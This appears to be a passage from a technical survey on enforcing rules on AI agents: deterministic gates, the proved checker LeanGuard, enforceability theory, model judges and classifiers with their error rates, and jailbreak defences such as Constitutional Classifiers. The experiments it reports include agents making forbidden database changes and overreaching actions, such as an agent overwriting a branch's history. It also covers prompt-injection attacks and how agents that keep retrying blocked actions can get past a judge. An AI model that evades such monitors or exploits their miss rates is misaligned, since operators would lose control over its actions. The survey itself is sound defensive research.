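| GPT-4o mini, all 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
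| GPT-4o mini, all 50 tasks, 15 new runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, the 26 tasks where a gate blocked a call (first experiment) | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, the other 24 tasks (first experiment) | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2, all 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Most of the gain came on tasks where the gates intervened, and the small rise on the other tasks could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs with the gates, compared with 8% without them. The repeat with 15 new runs makes it unlikely that the gain was luck, but it used the same tasks, so it does not show how well the gates would work on tasks their designers had not seen.

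GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model, but the gates still blocked at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs. Its success rate doubled from 33% to 67% on the 18 tasks where this happened and fell from 77% to 74% on the rest. The overall gain is less certain than for the small model. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and nobody has repeated the experiment.

In one task, the customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates solved this task in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. A reminder of the rule would probably not have helped, because the agent was mistaken about the facts of the booking, which the gate reads from the database. A firmer prompt might have prevented some of the other failures, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not separate the effect of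 the block from that of the explanation the agent receives with it.

The gates differed greatly in quality. The researchers counted a block as correct if the reference solution to the task also avoided the change that the blocked call would have made. Precision is the share of blocks that were correct.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
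| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy tickets (tested but left out of the final four) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate is as deterministic as the others, but 40 of its 42 blocks stopped a change that the correct solution needed. The cancellation gate made no mistakes in this audit. *Reason Less, Verify More* credits it with nearly all of the improvement because it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. But removing it from the full set of five lowered the rate by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6. Even the passenger-count gate, which made no wrong blocks, appeared to do harm, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. The count of correct blocks is better evidence for the cancellation gate.

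Blocking a call correctly also does not guarantee that the agent will finish its task. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini's calls, and the model failed all five times without finding a permitted plan.

The benefit disappeared where the tools already enforced the rules. In τ²-bench's shop domain, a forbidden cancellation raises an error and changes nothing. Success on eight tasks there was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The difference could be chance, but a bug in one gate also blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. An operator who controls the tool should usually put the rule inside it, where it applies to every program that uses the tool. A separate gate makes more sense when someone else controls the tool.

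### LeanGuard's proved checker

A rule can also fail because the program that evaluates it has a bug. LeanGuard reduces this risk by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs about the code. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit in the policy covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the evaluation produces no errors. If data is missing, LeanGuard blocks the call.

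The rules can require that something was true at the previous relevant step, happened at some earlier time, or has stayed true since a certain event. In the shop, for example, the customer must confirm an exchange before the agent makes it. The confirmation is valid once, and only for the exact arguments the customer saw.

The central proof shows that the checker's answer agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean for every possible history. Lean verifies this when developers build the policy, so a tool call does not wait for a new proof. The proof does not show that the rules capture what the company wanted. An AI tool drafted 45 rules from the written policies for the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

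The researchers tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, across 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher because the researchers could not check afterwards whether the customer had consented. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call took effect, which follows from its design, as does Agent-C's perfect compliance.

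Counting blocked calls overstates the harm prevented. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in two sets of guarded runs, but 551 of those calls were invalid, mostly because agents in the telecom tasks tried to use tools on the customer's own phone. In the unguarded runs, no call of this type changed anything.

In one set of guarded runs, the agent learned only that the blocked call had not run. In the other, it also received the violated rule and a hint, such as a suggestion to ask the customer for confirmation.

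| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | n/a | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that later went through properly | n/a | 34 | 48 |

Feedback clearly reduced repeated attempts. The share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to a still modest 9.1%, though the agent should never have taken some of these actions. Four of the five models completed more tasks with feedback than with a bare denial, but the overall gain of two points could be chance. Compared with having no guard, a bare denial reduced task completion by too much to be explained by chance, but the smaller loss with feedback could be chance.

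Nearly all of that loss came from the shop tasks, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% with feedback. Success rose by about 2.5 points in the airline and telecom tasks. This fits the airline experiment, where gates helped with permissive tools but did not help a shop whose tools enforced their own rules. But part of the loss may come from LeanGuard's rules. Its limit on how often an agent can modify an order is stricter than the shop's policy, and that rule applied to 158 of the blocked calls.

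Lean can also look for a corrected call without asking the model. The researchers replayed 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, and Lean found a permitted alternative for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. The search has run only on recorded denials, so its effect on a working agent is unknown.

On DTap, a second benchmark of attacks on agents, the researchers gave LeanGuard no authority to approve changes, so agents could only read data. The success rate of attacks placed directly in the prompt fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changes. Telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, was the exception. Agents there completed 75% of ordinary tasks, as before, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.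 LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in the 289 attacks that still succeeded across the benchmark. The harm in those attacks was in the agent's text, such as a wrong bill amount or a request for the customer's card details.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules software can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a violation. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, and it has to refuse at a definite step. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation can be recognized after finitely many steps, when nothing the program does later could make the run acceptable. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property, and the sequence of steps that proves the violation a bad prefix. The term "safety property" also covers rules that have nothing to do with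 preventing harm.

The daily cap and the ban on sending after revocation are both safety properties. The cap's bad prefixes are the histories that end with a transfer over the limit, and no later action undoes the violation. Schneider's example from online commerce, the rule that a customer who pays will get the service, is not a safety property. If the seller has not delivered yet, it might still deliver later, so no finite history proves a violation. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it delivers, but the seller could comply by doing nothing.

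If a rule has a deadline, a monitor can detect a violation but cannot always prevent it. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it, because stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the limit counts the program's steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit.

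Ray proves that no gate can enforce the rule that the payments assistant must eventually follow every payment with a confirmation, if payments are irreversible. To enforce the rule, the gate must prevent every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys it. Suppose two runs begin with the same payment, but the agent later sends a confirmation in only the first. The gate cannot distinguish them when the payment arrives. If it allows the payment, the second run breaks the rule and the payment can't be reversed. If it blocks the payment or replaces it with a different action, it interferes with the first run. Replacing it with an equivalent payment would still leave the second run without a confirmation.

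*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, it could hold back the payment until the agent asks to send the confirmation, and then carry out both. This works only if the payment can wait. A bank that accepts scheduled payments may allow that, but an agent often needs the result of one call before it makes the next. The monitor would have to tell the agent that the payment was pending, and the agent might then decide not to send the confirmation.

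Changing the rule is often easier. The gate could require a confirmation before the payment. It could also block every other tool until the confirmation goes out, although the agent might then stop. Alternatively, the developer could offer a single tool that pays and confirms, so that ordinary code sends the confirmation.

Ray's theorem extends Schneider's result to agents whose tool calls contain data such as names and amounts. It assumes a fixed set of facts that the gate can look up, and it covers rules that permit at least one run. A deterministic gate can enforce such a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise every history that has not yet broken it. In Ray's model, this memory is a finite set of states, a limited number of stored values, and counters for each key, such as a recipient and a date.

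One half of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the history and refuses any action that would complete a bad prefix, as the pseudocode for the cap does. The other half generalises the argument about payments. If a rule is not a safety property, some forbidden run looks acceptable at every step, because each of its beginnings could still continue into a permitted run. A gate that never interferes with permitted runs must allow every one of those steps, so it lets the whole forbidden run through. Randomising some of the gate's decisions does not avoid this. By Ray's classification, AgentSpec can enforce rules within these limits, provided that code can evaluate their conditions correctly.

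### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

A gate that enforces a rule perfectly is still useless if the rule can never fire. For example, a developer might mistype a condition so that the rule applies only when a total is both above 500 and below 50. A program that finds all such mistakes before an agent goes into use would help.

Ray proves that if the rule language is rich enough, no program can correctly decide for every rule whether it ever fires. Two counters are enough to make this question undecidable if a rule can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero, because such counters can imitate any computer program. One can write a rule that imitates a program step by step and fires when the program halts. A program that could always decide whether such a rule ever fires could also decide whether any program ever halts, which is known to be impossible. Enforcing the rule is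 still straightforward, since the gate only has to update its counters after each action.

The question becomes decidable in a more restricted language. Its counters can only go up, and a rule can compare them with fixed numbers but not with each other. Counters for different recipients must also be independent. The language can still express spending caps, rate limits, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending after revocation.

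The daily cap shows why these restrictions help. A total above 50,000 cents never comes back down, so the checking program can treat all such totals as one value, leaving 50,002 values to consider. Since one recipient's total never affects another's, the program needs to examine only one recipient, however many the assistant may pay. The search is therefore finite. In general, such a search needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, although it may take a long time.

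A small change to the rule can take it outside this language. For example, if Dana returns 100 euros and the operator wants that to restore 100 euros of her allowance, the counter has to go down. Ray's method then no longer guarantees an answer, although the rule may still be possible to analyse.

### The facts behind a verdict

Every guarantee in this section depends on the facts the gate receives. Schneider assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step correctly, that it can stop the program, and that the program cannot tamper with it. The terms in a rule must also match what the software can do. A ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the developer has found every way to send a message, and some may be hard to find. If the payments assistant had a second tool for scheduling payments, a cap on `transfer` would not cover it.

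The facts used to check a call can be wrong even when every call passes through the gate. LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's own systems, so an email claiming the customer has approved a purchase does not count as approval. In the τ²-bench tests, however, a language model stood in for the screen on which the customer would confirm a change, and it sometimes produced wrong confirmations. In those cases, LeanGuard applied the rule correctly to a false fact, and its proof was still valid.

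*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to rely on a language model for some of the facts its rules check. The system describes each proposed call with a fixed set of records, such as whether the task permits the tool and where an argument came from. Before deployment, a solver searches all possible combinations of these records for one that would violate a stated security requirement, and the rules go into use only if it finds none. At runtime, ordinary code computes the verdict from the records, but a language model fills in those that require an understanding of text. If an attacker's account number arrives in an email and the model records that it came from the user, the system may allow the transfer even though the solver's result was correct.

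The assistant's rule on personal data has the same weakness, because it relies on a judge to decide whether the email contains any. Ray's theorem assumes the judge's answers are correct. If the judge misses personal data, even a perfectly written gate will let the email through.

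## Classifiers and model judges and their error rates

Some rules depend on meaning, so a gate needs a judge to apply them. For example, the judge may have to decide whether "clean up my branches" permits an agent to delete shared work. Operators need to know how often the judge errs and how those errors add up over many actions.

### From a score to a verdict

A language model needs only a prompt to act as a judge. In Ray's experiments, the model is prompted to rate from 0 to 100 how likely a proposed action is to violate a safety, security, privacy, authorisation or financial policy. Ordinary code takes the first whole number in the reply and divides it by 100. The gate blocks the action if this score is at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it blocks a transfer that scores 0.62 and allows one that scores 0.41.

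The code also needs a rule for replies that contain no number. Ray gives them a score of 0.5, so an unreadable reply blocks the action when the threshold is 0.5, but raising the threshold to 0.7 makes the gate fail open and let the action through.

Some judges return a score without writing any text. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that asks a model fixed questions about a tool call, such as whether the user requested this cancellation, and the model returns a probability for each possible answer. To avoid acting on uncertain answers, the system counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or lower. These probabilities may not match real frequencies, and the researchers had to test each check on actual conversations. On airline tasks, they switched off a check meant to stop the agent from handing customers to a human too early, because it had flagged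 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that the agent had otherwise handled successfully.

### Why fewer misses mean more false blocks

Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable actions, because the scores of the two overlap. For example, an acceptable email about a celebrity's published illness may score higher than a prohibited one that mentions a customer's diagnosis in passing.

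Ray's simulated judge shows how steep the trade-off can be. Its scores for acceptable actions follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for violations follow one centred on 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. These curves imply the following error rates:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.66 | 20% | 5% |
| 1.22 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.86 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.17 | 1% | 43% |
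| −0.59 | 0.1% | 72% |

Reducing the miss rate from 10% to 5% raises the false-block rate by 9 percentage points, and reducing it from 5% to 1% adds another 23. The last few violations are hard to catch without more false blocks because their scores fall in the same range as those of most acceptable actions.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, sets a limit on this trade-off. The best possible rule compares how common each kind of case is among violations with how common it is among acceptable actions, and blocks the cases with the highest ratio of the first to the second. Ray applies the lemma to gates and concludes that no threshold or wrapper can do better with the same information. An operator who wants fewer errors of both kinds needs a judge that has more relevant information or uses its information better.

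Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this trade-off in a product. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. The company accepted many false blocks because it thought misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. It uses the term "safety margin" for requests that it blocks even though they are very probably harmless. In August 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules in more detail and retrained it, fallbacks to the less capable model fell by about 85% in its tests.

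Anthropic says that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and professional research that could be used for harm. But Anthropic gives no miss rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a narrower margin. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide margin, this time because the model is better at hacking.

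### From Llama Guard to Constitutional Classifiers

Meta's Llama Guard, published in 2023, was an early judge for chatbot conversations. It is a language model trained to label requests and replies as safe or unsafe. Ray tested a later version, Llama Guard 3, on agents. On 60 hand-picked tool calls, it missed 15% of violations and blocked 9% of acceptable calls. On instructions from AgentDojo, it missed 46% of the attackers' goals and blocked 10% of the legitimate requests. Ray attributes this to the model's categories of harmful content, which only partly match the rules an agent has to follow. For example, a request to forward a bank statement may be a theft even though it contains nothing offensive.

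Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. They mainly protect against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generated training examples from a constitution, a written list of what is and isn't allowed. It then trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen replies.

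Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. It also describes an updated version, which Anthropic tested on synthetic attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

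Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) present the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the request, since a reply can look harmless out of context. This worked better but used more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. In the final version, the screening classifier is a probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute, but it requires access to the model's internals. In a month of real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier.

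| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts by testers | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

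One attack exposed a serious weakness by obtaining detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No tester found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. *Exstill* (2026), a survey of how leading developers screen their traffic, still cited the 1% figure and the 0.05% refusal rate in November.

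The reduction in compute is large and easy to measure. The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% of its 2025 system, but the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it and set a new threshold. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain because the counts are so small. At the rate testers found serious weaknesses in the two-classifier cascade, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 on average, so finding one is not a clear improvement. Experts outside the official testing programme also found attacks on the cascade that worked on all the questions, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

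### A judge for tool calls

Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a judge, rather than the user, approves risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the judge as a Claude model that works in two stages. It first gives an immediate yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons at length and decides again.

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This stops the agent from persuading the judge to make a bad decision. It also made the judge more accurate on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions than it was with the full transcript. Extra information can distract a judge, even though it would not harm an ideal decision rule.

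| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged. This reduces false blocks, but the second stage cannot catch dangerous actions that the first one missed, and it releases some that the first one caught. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For instance, one user had said "Clean up the PR", and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

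Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but the difference is very large. Their rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

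The judge missed 12% of a set of synthetic attacks built with the safety company Apollo Research. Its miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context about the code it was protecting. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Like Llama Guard's results, these figures describe performance on a particular set of cases, so an operator whose agent issues refunds cannot assume that any of them will apply to that agent.

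### When violations are rare

In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, 2% broke the rule and nearly three in four blocks were mistakes. The share of mistaken blocks is much higher when violations are rarer. Suppose agents take one million actions, 100 of which are violations, and a judge misses 5% of the violations and falsely flags 1% of the acceptable actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
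|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or about one in 106, are real violations. A person spending two minutes on each alert would need about 336 hours to find them.

A lower miss rate would barely help, because catching all 100 violations would add only five real alerts. Reducing the false-block rate to 0.05% would help much more, since it would leave about 500 false alerts and roughly one alert in six would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-block rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

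How disruptive a false alert is depends on how the system responds to it. When Claude Code's judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so according to Anthropic a false block leads to a single retry. An operator could tolerate 10,000 retries in a million actions more easily than 10,000 interruptions of a human reviewer.

### Errors over a long run

A small error rate per action can become a large one per task. Let q be the share of the agent's proposals that are violations, β the judge's miss rate, and H the number of steps in the run. At each step, the probability that the agent proposes a violation and the judge misses it is qβ. If the steps are independent, the probability that this never happens in the run is (1 − qβ)^H. The probability that at least one violation gets through is therefore

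1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

With q = 0.01, β = 0.1 and H = 100, this is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. It rises to 39% with 500 steps and 63% with 1,000. To reduce the risk for 100 steps to 1%, the operator would need to lower the miss rate from 10% to about 1%, which would raise false blocks from 11% to 43% for the simulated judge above.

The formula assumes that q and β are the same at every step and that steps are independent. Real errors tend to cluster. An agent that has misunderstood its task may repeat the same violation, and the judge may make the same mistake about it each time. If the average rates stay the same, clustering means that fewer runs contain a miss but that those runs contain more of them. The chance of at least one miss cannot exceed H × q × β, which is 10% here, so 9.5% is close to the maximum for these averages.

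More seriously, blocking can change the averages, as Ray's closed-loop experiment showed. Suppose an agent responds to each block by retrying the forbidden action in a slightly different form, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the judge. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Limiting retries lowers that chance. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row, and at least one of three attempts would succeed 27% of the time.

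False blocks accumulate too. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 acceptable calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Ending the run whenever a call is blocked would make long tasks very unreliable.

### A comparison of 23 judges

Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were legitimate user requests and 35 were goals that attackers try to make the agent pursue. The judges included open models, commercial models and models built as guards. To compare them without choosing a threshold, Ray used AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen acceptable item, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

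The 23 judges scored between 0.660 and 0.858. Larger models were not consistently better. Ray compared every judge with Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google that scored 0.813, and none was better by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, but whether it was significantly worse depended on which of two standard corrections was used.

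This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. Ray estimates that detecting a difference of 0.05 would take 269 to 1,977 items, depending on the judge. On the set of 60 tool calls, AUC did improve with size in a family of four Qwen models, from 0.53 for the smallest to 0.998 for the largest.

The AgentDojo test also gave the judges each instruction without the conversation or any sign of who wrote it, information that a working judge might need. A payment instruction can be legitimate when it comes from the user and an attack when it arrives in an email, a distinction that Ray tests separately. Some of the low scores may therefore be due more to the test material than to the judges.

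AUC alone is not enough for choosing a judge. Three judges with an AUC of about 0.81 differed visibly in how many violations they caught at the low false-block rates that a gate often needs.

### What calibration promises

An operator can set the threshold from examples of known violations. Ray does this with conformal risk control. To keep the miss rate at or below a target τ, the operator has the judge score n violations and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1) × τ, rounded down.

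With 19 violations and a target of 5%, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. A new violation gets through only if it scores lower than all of them. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of coming last is 1 in 20, or 5%. This result does not depend on the judge's accuracy or the distribution of its scores.

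With fewer than 19 violations, k is 0, and the method can meet a 5% target only by blocking everything. This happened with all 23 judges because Ray split 35 violations between setting the threshold and testing it, which left only 17 or 18 for each. The failure was due to too few examples, so it is weak evidence about the judges themselves.

More examples would fix that problem but would not reduce the overlap between scores. With a 10% target, the method gave Gemma 2 9B a usable threshold. The judge then missed only about 1% of violations, but it blocked 78% of acceptable requests. With a 20% target, it missed about 14% of violations, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm that the true rate was below 20%.

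The guarantee applies to the miss rate averaged over possible calibration samples and future violations, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that misses more than the target. A judge may also miss one kind of violation far more often than another. The guarantee does not limit false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it.

It also applies to one action at a time. To limit the risk over a whole run, Ray divides the target by the number of steps. A 5% limit over 100 steps requires a miss rate of 0.05% per step, and the operator needs at least 1,999 example violations to avoid blocking everything. Calibrating on complete runs avoids the division, but past runs must be representative of future ones.

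The main assumption is that the calibration violations and future violations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This may stop being true when the operator adds a tool, switches to a new model or takes on different customers. It also fails if someone disguises violations so that the judge gives them low scores.

### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that no number of updates can close every gap in a set of guardrails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, summarised the result in June as showing that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

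The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. It assumes that prompts can be of any length and that the policy forbids infinitely many of them, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. It treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

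1. Choose a large number n. For each forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n".
2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
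4. This program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n.
5. If the program ever output some x, then a program shorter than n would output x, and the statement that the checker had accepted would be false. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker cannot verify any of these true statements.

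Vassilev's argument does not support its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statements the checker cannot verify are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden, and it can do this without knowing anything about such programs. The search in step 3 even assumes a way to list all forbidden prompts up to any given length, which a guardrail could use to recognise them.

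The conclusion also has simple counterexamples. A guardrail that blocks every prompt cannot be evaded, and neither can one that accepts only "yes" and "no", if both are harmless. The theorem would have to require that the guardrail let through a wide range of useful prompts, and Vassilev's does not. A second version of the proof covers real models, which limit prompt length, but it relies on the same statement about programs and has the same gap.

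Good practical evidence supports the more modest claim that determined people will keep finding ways past guardrails on open-ended conversation. Testers found at least one serious weakness in every system that Cunningham and colleagues tried. Whether or not the proof is correct, NIST sensibly recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

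Even a valid proof that some prompt will always get through would not show how often a judge misses violations. A judge that misses half of all violations and one that misses one in a billion are both imperfect, but the second is far more useful. NIST also points out that the proof doesn't give attackers a way to find such a prompt.

Such a proof also would not rule out reliable checks on narrow tasks. For example, the payments assistant's gate on `transfer` enforces the daily cap by simple arithmetic, whatever prompt led the model to propose a payment.

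## Why permitted actions can still produce unexpected results

The gate on `transfer` can guarantee that the assistant pays nobody more than 500 euros a day, but not that the right person gets the money or that the user wanted to pay at all. A gate checks an action against its rules using the facts available to it, so an action can pass every rule and still be wrong because of some other fact. In each of the five cases below, the gate works as designed but lacks one such fact.

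### The meaning of a message

Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell the landlord that the rent will be two days late, and the assistant writes that the user is moving out at the end of the month. The landlord is on the approved list, so the gate allows the email without checking its content. Searching the body for phone numbers or account numbers would not catch the error either, because the email contains none.

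Coding agents raise the same problem. An agent with permission to edit a file can put malicious code in it, and a monitor that tracks only which files change will record an ordinary edit. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based monitor on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. The paper estimates that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other are beyond any monitor based on formal rules and need a language model to inspect the content.

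### Harmless steps that add up

The user asks the assistant to settle all outstanding invoices, which are 12 bills of 450 euros from different suppliers. Each payment is below the cap per recipient. Together they take 5,400 euros from an account that held 6,000, and the next day's rent payment of 1,100 euros fails. The gate had no information about the payments' combined effect. A cap on total spending would have stopped this, but someone has to think of each harmful combination before writing a rule against it.

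*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that operate computers, focuses on this problem. Each step in a task may look reasonable, but together the steps lead to results such as unauthorised access or deleted data. In some tasks, the attacker has divided a harmful goal into innocent-looking subtasks.

*SEAM* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the harm appears only when the agent combines what it has read. If I is the user's instruction and o₁ to oₙ are the screens the agent reads, each task must satisfy three conditions:

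- harm(I) = false
- harm(oᵢ) = false for every i
- harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

Here, an action counts as harmful if a careful reader of the material would conclude that it hurts the person it is meant to help. Each task puts a fact about a person, a fact about an object and the link between them on different pages. For the payments assistant, one email might mention that a colleague's daughter has a severe nut allergy, another might mention that the daughter is called Mia, and a shop's page might list almonds in a gift hamper. If the user asks the assistant to send Mia the hamper, no single message or page contains a reason to refuse.

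### Facts that change

In January, the user puts a supplier's email address on the approved list. The supplier closes in May, and another company takes over the address. In June, the assistant tries to send a document full of personal data there, and the gate allows the email because the address is still on the list. The rule was sensible in January, but the gate has no information about who now reads mail sent to that address.

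The gap between check and action can also be much shorter. Suppose the assistant looks up an invoice and finds it unpaid, the user pays it by phone a minute later, and the assistant then pays it again. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the software checks a fact at one moment and relies on it at another. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents, which often read a state in one step and act on it in a later step without checking whether it has changed. An attacker can exploit the gap by changing something in between, but errors like the double payment can happen without one.

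A simple defence is to block an action if the relevant record has changed since the agent read it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that many changes do not matter. In its example, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. An audit note and a failed validation would both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. Checking the version would stop the agent in both cases, while rechecking the snapshot's eligibility at the moment of the write would stop it only when validation had failed.

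The same method would prevent the double payment if the gate looked up the invoice again just before the transfer. It works less well for the supplier's address, since there may be no database that records who reads it.

### Requests from someone without authority

The assistant receives an email asking for a deposit of 300 euros and pays it, although the user never asked for the payment. The gate checks the recipient and the amount, which is under the cap, but has no record of who made the request.

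Ray tested whether judges take the source of a request into account, using 123 AgentDojo tasks, of which 97 were legitimate requests and 26 were attackers' goals. For each task, Ray took the final tool call and made two versions of the record around it, both containing the same call, instruction and unrelated text. In the authorised version, Ray attributed the instruction to the trusted user and the unrelated text to an untrusted tool result. The unauthorised version swapped these sources.

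For each pair, a judge got one point if it gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score, half a point for a tie, and none otherwise. The final column is the average over all 123 pairs.

| Size of judge | Unauthorised version scored higher | Equal scores | Authorised version scored higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
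| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

A check that reads only the action must score exactly 0.5, because its input is identical for the authorised and unauthorised versions of each call. Making the check random does not help, because it would still block a given call with the same probability whoever asked for it. Across the pairs, it would block the same share of authorised calls as unauthorised ones, so its false-block rate and miss rate would always add up to 100%. Reducing misses to 5% would mean blocking 95% of the authorised calls.

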